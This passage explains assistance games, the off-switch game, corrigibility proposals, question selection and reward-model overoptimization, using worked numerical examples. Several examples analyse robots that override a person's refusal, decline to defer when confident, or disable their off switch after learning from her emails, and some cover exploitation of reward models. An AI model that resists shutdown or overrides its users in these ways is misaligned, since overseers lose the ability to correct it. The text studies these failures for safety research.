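2. *Act cautiously.* The worst result of tidying is −1, so the robot leaves the desk alone.
3. *Let her decide.* The robot announces its plan, and she allows it or stops it.
4. *Ask.* The robot asks what she wants, treats her answer as evidence and then makes its own decision.

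People can misjudge what is good for them, so suppose she judges correctly with probability q. Letting her decide is then worth

0.7 × q − 0.3 × (1 − q) = q − 0.3

Consulting her is better than tidying at once only if q is above 0.7. At q = 0.9, consulting her is worth 0.6, so the robot should do it as long as the interruption reduces that value by less than 0.2.

| Chance she judges correctly | Tidy at once | Leave it alone | Let her decide | Ask, then choose |
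|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 90% | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 100% | 0.4 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The last two columns differ only when she is unreliable. At q = 0.6, a "no" lowers the probability that she would like a tidy desk from 0.7 to 0.61. Tidying is still the better choice, so a robot that treats her answer purely as evidence will tidy the desk even though she told it not to. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a similar general result from Smitha Milli and three co-authors, who found that a machine with a good model of people who make mistakes can serve them better by not always obeying them.

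Averaging already takes large losses into account. If tidying might destroy papers worth 10 to her, the average value of tidying would be 0.7 − 3 = −2.3, and the robot would leave the desk alone. A worst-case rule adds protection when the robot's probabilities are wrong, but it rules out most useful actions, because almost any action could turn out to be unwelcome.

### Assistance games

An *assistance game* is a model of a person and a machine who share a goal that only the person knows. It consists of:

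- the possible situations, the actions open to each player, and how those actions change the situation;
- the preference parameter θ, which the person knows, and the machine's prior over it;
- a reward R that depends on the situation, both players' actions and θ, and that both players receive;
- a discount factor γ for later rewards.

The players try to maximise

E[Σ_t γ^t × R(s_t, a_t^H, a_t^R; θ)]

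where a^H is the person's action and a^R the machine's. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trace the idea to two papers, by Alan Fern and colleagues in 2014 and Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2016. The second called it *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*.

In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the machine watches someone who acts as if she were alone. In an assistance game, she can choose actions that teach the machine something, and the machine's own actions affect what it learns. Its reward is also her true utility rather than her rating, so it gains nothing by fooling her. The standard game assumes that she knows θ. Chan and colleagues dropped this assumption in their work on people who are still learning their own tastes.

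Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show why it matters whether a robot expects a person to teach it. In their example, a person and a robot are building a shape from blocks, and each has one block left to place. The low shape needs both blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The robot's prior for the low shape is 0.2, and the person puts her block at the side.

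A robot that reads this literally reasons that she would certainly do so if she wanted the low shape, and would do so half the time if she wanted the tall one. Its probability for the low shape rises to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.33

so it finishes the tall shape. If she had put her block on top, it would also have built the tall shape. She therefore has no way to get the low one, however carefully she acts. This happens whenever the prior for the low shape is below 1/3.

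A robot that expects her to be teaching it interprets her move differently. If she wanted the tall shape, she could have made that obvious by placing her block on top, so the robot concludes from a block at the side that she wants the low shape. She can now get either shape, whatever the robot believed at first.

The benefit depends on her considering what the robot will infer from her actions. If she places blocks without doing so, the robot that expects teaching builds the wrong shape 40% of the time, compared with 20% for the literal robot. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that the robot that expects teaching is still easier to control because it responds more to what she does. This holds for someone who learns how the robot works, but they tested the idea only by calculation.

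People and machines could also develop such conventions over time. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies repeated games and gives efficient methods that let both players learn to do nearly as well as the best pair of strategies.

### The off-switch game

Letting the person decide includes letting her turn the machine off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask when a machine would have a reason to allow this. Their robot can act immediately without consulting her, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and wait for her to let the robot continue or switch it off.

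Let U be the action's utility to her and π(U) the probability that she allows it. The robot's gain from waiting is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

If she always judges correctly, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her. In the desk example it is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, the loss she avoids by stopping the robot when she doesn't want the desk tidied. Δ is again the value of information, because the robot learns from her decision whether U is above or below zero.

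The result requires her decision to depend on U. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, waiting would be worth only 0.2, and the robot would do better to protect itself. The result also requires the robot to be uncertain about U, because a robot that was certain would gain nothing by waiting even for a perfect judge, and would lose by waiting for an imperfect one.

### When the person makes mistakes

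Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

For a robot whose belief about U is normal, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they prove that

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(she overrules it)

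The slope π′ measures how quickly her chance of allowing the action rises as the action gets better. The first term is what the robot gains from the information in her decisions, and the second is what it would lose if she overruled it at random.

Suppose μ is 0.4 and she allows the action when it seems good to her, but her impression has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1.

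| Robot's uncertainty (σ) | Gain from letting her decide |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.12 |
| 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.11 |

An uncertain robot gives the woman the final say but a confident one does not, even though she is equally reliable in both cases. In the desk example, if the robot thinks tidying is right with probability p, where p is above a half, letting her decide is worth p + q − 1 and tidying at once is worth 2p − 1. The robot should therefore defer exactly when q is greater than p, meaning that she is more likely to be right than it is.

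A person can judge more accurately when the stakes are higher. Under the logit rule, someone who judges correctly 70% of the time when ±1 is at stake does so 93% of the time at ±3. These errors only slightly weaken the case for an off switch, because they are rare when the stakes are highest. Errors caused by false beliefs, however, may not become rarer as the stakes rise.

If a designer tries to guarantee deference by making the robot less certain than its evidence warrants, the robot may defer when acting would be better. For example, if p is really 0.95 and q is 0.9, a robot that defers gets 0.85, when it could have got 0.9 by acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from.

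### A machine that has finished learning

Critics object that this kind of deference is temporary. Each answer she gives makes the robot more certain, and it stops deferring once p passes q. A robot that had learned all it could about her would have no reason to leave its off switch working, and it might also be the most capable robot she had ever dealt with.

The robot may also have sources of information other than her, a limitation that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose q is 0.9 and the robot can find out for certain from her emails whether she wants the desk tidied. If it reads them and then lets her decide, she will wrongly stop it one time in ten when it is right, so the plan is worth 0.63. If it first disables the switch, the plan is worth 0.7.

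Acting this way helps her if the machine's beliefs are accurate, but an off switch is mainly useful when they are not. Suppose the robot is 95% sure about desks like hers, but is right about only 70% of them. It expects to gain 0.05 by acting without her but actually loses 0.2, and it can't detect the mistake from its own calculation.

A better reply is that the machine should rarely become so certain. However many ratings the tea shop's computer collected, it could never separate the quality of the tea from the customer's bias. A robot that allows for such errors still has a reason to consult people, but only if its designers thought to include those errors in its model.

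Other researchers want to build in *corrigibility*, a willingness to accept correction and shutdown, as a separate requirement instead of relying on uncertainty. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result assumes a machine that is already trying to maximise a person's utility, which nobody knows how to ensure. It proposes a way to modify any goal so that a machine pursuing it accepts updates to that goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses a small set of separate utilities to guarantee corrigibility in a version of the off-switch game where the person and the machine each see things the other doesn't. In that version, even a perfectly rational person can make the wrong decision if she lacks a fact that the machine has, and the machine may then prefer not to let her decide.

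In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) explain why a reward for obeying shutdown commands isn't enough. Suppose obeying is worth 10 and each finished task is worth 1. A machine with eleven tasks left would score higher by ignoring the command. Any finite reward has this problem if the number of tasks can grow. They propose a *lexicographic* utility, which compares options first by whether they obey the command and considers the tasks only to break ties, so no number of tasks can outweigh obeying.

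Such absolute priorities are hard to apply when outcomes are uncertain. If "do not kill" came before everything else, a robot could never drive a car, because every trip carries some risk of killing someone. Benavoli and colleagues think a shutdown command is easier to handle because its meaning is clear, as long as people prepare for the consequences, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot. They leave open how to build such a utility into a real system.

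### When she can't rank the options

Benavoli and colleagues also study how a machine's way of learning affects whether it defers. They simulated 1,000 sets of preferences and gave robots 30 noisy comparisons from each. Each robot could then carry out a new action, do nothing or let the person decide. Robots that kept only a single best estimate of the utility function never let the person decide. Robots that kept a posterior sometimes did, and the choice among three methods of approximating it made little difference.

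The zero follows from the mathematics, since a robot that treats its best guess as certain has nothing to learn from someone who makes mistakes. If communicating carries a penalty, such a robot won't consult even a person who never makes mistakes. The experiment's more useful result is that a rough posterior does nearly as well as an accurate one.

The argument about incomplete preferences begins with how developers collect comparisons, which usually requires raters to pick one of two answers even if they can't say that either is better. Suppose a woman is choosing between two flats. Flat A scores 2 points higher for quiet, and flat B scores 1.8 points higher for its commute. The weight she puts on quiet averages about 0.5, with the rest on the commute, and varies from one occasion to the next with a standard deviation of 0.1. She picks A when the weight on quiet is above 1.8/3.8 = 0.47,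 which happens about 60% of the time.

Now suppose flat C scores 0.2 higher than flat D for quiet and has the same commute. She always picks C. The average gap in weighted utility is 0.1 for both pairs, so a machine that assumes a single utility function and equal noise can't explain why her choices are consistent for only one pair. It may conclude that she makes careless mistakes about A and B, when she actually can't settle a hard trade-off. A robot that relies on a single best estimate of her utility function would then have a reason to overrule her.

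Benavoli and colleagues would let a person answer that she can't compare two options. The machine would keep a separate utility function for each consideration and prefer one option to another only when all the functions agree. Under this unanimity rule, deferring to a person who judges correctly is never worse than acting without her.

They conclude that safe machines *need* to represent incomplete preferences, but their results don't go that far. Even when deferring is never worse than acting, a machine may find the two incomparable, and then the rule doesn't require it to defer. A machine that keeps one uncertain utility function can also defer to people who appear to make mistakes, as the robots in their own simulations did. Their evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that forcing people to choose can make them look less reliable than they are.

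### Choosing what to ask

A person will answer only so many questions, so a machine has to choose them well. A common method is to ask the question with the highest *information gain*, which is the expected fall in the machine's uncertainty about θ:

I = H(θ) − E[H(θ | answer)]

H is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty.

The most informative question isn't always the most useful. If the woman's answers are right 90% of the time, the robot gains 0.46 bits by asking about the desk. It could instead ask whether she would like her pens sorted by colour, when sorting them is equally likely to be worth +0.1 or −0.1 to her. That question gains 0.53 bits, because the robot starts out less certain of the answer. But it is worth only 0.04 to her, while the question about the desk is worth 0.2.

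*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) has an assistant weigh how much an answer would improve its help against the burden of getting it. The user can set how heavily to count reading a question, writing a reply and receiving the wrong kind of help. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) studies users who may lose patience. In its user study, people described an image they had seen and answered up to 15 questions from an assistant trying to have it recreated, but they could stop at any time. Because such users may stop early, the assistant should ask its most valuable questions first.

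A machine's objective also affects which proposals it makes to people. Suppose a robot can suggest either of two changes to its user. The small one would improve her life by 0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the large one by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. If she judges correctly, she will accept the small change 98% of the time and the large one 84% of the time. Letting her decide is worth 0.20 on average for the small change and 1.08 for the large one. A robot built to win her approval should therefore suggest the small change, while one built to help her should suggest the large one. Benavoli and colleagues call the approval-seeking strategy "corporate", because it leads to many interactions and companies often charge by use.

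Questions can also repair a flawed demonstration. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee might keep it carefully away from her laptop but forget about the people nearby. A robot that takes the demonstration at face value will believe that she doesn't mind coffee near people, and will waste its first questions on undoing that belief. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, have the robot sort the features of the task into three groups before it asks anything:

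- For features that the person demonstrated well, it keeps what it learned.
- For features that she neglected, it discards what it learned and starts with no opinion.
- For features that have nothing to do with the task, such as the distance to an apple, it assumes a weight near zero.

It then asks her to compare pairs of movements, choosing each pair by information gain. Most of its remaining uncertainty is about the neglected features, so most of its questions are about them too.

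In simulations with a robot arm, the movements this method favoured scored 13.0% higher on the true reward than the standard method's after five questions, and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest improvement in any setting was 30.8%, after four questions. The advantage was generally greatest with few questions.

Merker and colleagues also had the robot tell people which feature it was unsure about. In a study with 12 participants, the better starting beliefs and these explanations each improved what the robot learned, and they worked best together. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer, though participants didn't clearly prefer having them.

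Explanations have a drawback when the user thinks only about the distance to people, because her answers then don't show how to balance it against the distance to the laptop. In the simulations where the user had neglected one feature, the robot's performance with explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined. One participant wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature.

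The study tested communication more than the discovery of values, because the researchers told participants what to care about. They also gave the robot the correct list of neglected features. Without that list, a robot has to identify these features from the demonstrations. In simulation, a robot that wrongly discarded a well-taught feature started from a worse position.

### Searching too hard

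Acting on average estimates becomes riskier when a machine searches through a huge number of options, because the option with the highest estimate is usually overrated. This is called the optimizer's curse. The problem can be more serious with reward models, since searching harder past a certain point leads to answers that are actually worse.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this in 2022 in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one reward model as a stand-in for human judges and trained others to imitate it. They then optimised a language model against the imitations and tracked how the stand-in scored its answers. When the language model generated n answers and kept the one with the highest imitation score, the stand-in's score changed by about

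d × (a − b × d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the language model's new behaviour and its original behaviour, so it measures how far the search has moved the model. The constants a and b depend on the reward model. Choosing the best of n answers gives a divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n.

If a were 1 and b were 0.25, the true score would peak at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 147 answers. With about 24 million answers, the improvement would be gone. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall with a slightly different formula. Larger reward models gave better results.

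The optimizer's curse alone doesn't explain the fall, because an overrated option can still be the best one available. Searching harder does harm when some estimates are much less reliable than others, as with the online tips about cafés. Reward models tend to be least reliable on answers unlike those in their training data, and a harder search is more likely to find such answers. Merker and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Tian, Wu and Bajcsy on a related danger in robotics, where a reward model trained only on acceptable behaviour overrates behaviour that people reject.

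A machine also has reason to expect unfamiliar outcomes to be bad. People have already arranged much of their surroundings to suit themselves, so a large change that nobody asked for is more likely to make things worse than better. The machine's prior over the value of such a change should therefore have a low mean as well as a wide spread.

One remedy is a *pessimistic estimate*, which subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. Suppose a familiar answer scores 6 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a strange one scores 8 with a standard deviation of 3. Subtracting one standard deviation gives 5.5 and 5, so the machine chooses the familiar answer. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), Audrey Huang and colleagues prove that choosing the best of n answers can fail in this way when n is large, and give a pessimistic method whose performance doesn't fall as n grows.

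The machine still needs a measure of how uncertain its estimates are. Developers often train an *ensemble* of several reward models and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. But models trained on the same data share many errors. Suppose each model's error has a variance of 1, of which 0.8 is shared by all the models. The scores of ten models will differ with a standard deviation of only about 0.45, while the error in their average has a standard deviation of 0.91. If raters like flattery, every model will reward it, so disagreement between the models won't reveal the error. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found such shared errors in *Helping or Herding?* (2023), where ensembles reduced the exploitation of reward models but didn't eliminate it.

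Developers can also limit the search. They often penalise a chatbot for moving far from its original behaviour, although in Gao and colleagues' experiments this worked no better than stopping the training early. Another limit is quantilisation, which chooses at random among good options. Knowing where to stop is difficult because the reward model's score keeps rising after the true value has begun to fall. Fresh human judgments of the new answers can show when this happens, so human feedback is worth collecting during optimisation as well as before it.

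### An assistant that doesn't know the plan

Until recently, researchers had tested assistance games only on problems with about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals in the video game Minecraft. A player sees the blueprint of a house and starts to build it. The assistant can also place and break blocks but can't see the blueprint. Both gain 1 point for each correct action and lose 1 for each incorrect one.

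With a standard reinforcement learning method, most of the assistant's early actions were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing, and the best version completed only about 7% of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues' method, AssistanceZero, separates learning what the player wants from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts the blueprint and the player's next moves, and the program uses those predictions to search through possible sequences of actions.

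The assistant needed a realistic partner to train with. Simulated players that only pursued the goal built much faster than people do, and players that only imitated recorded games built too slowly. A combination of the two, based on 18 games by five people, came close to human speed.

The table shows how assistants performed with this simulated player. The imitation-trained assistant learned from examples of a human expert helping.

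| Assistant | House completed | Player's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitation-trained | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. AssistanceZero also learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the other extra blocks.

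This is good evidence that a machine can help someone while remaining unsure of her goal, and that the method works beyond toy problems. But the player could see the goal as a blueprint, so θ was definite and she knew what it was. The game also didn't test whether the assistant would let her switch it off.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in the same way, with one language model playing a user who has a hidden task and another judging whether the chatbot completed it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* already tests its assistant on simulated users, and gives it an imperfect model of them because a real assistant's model of people would also be wrong. However, simulated users start with a written description of what they want, which a real person shopping for a sweater may not have.
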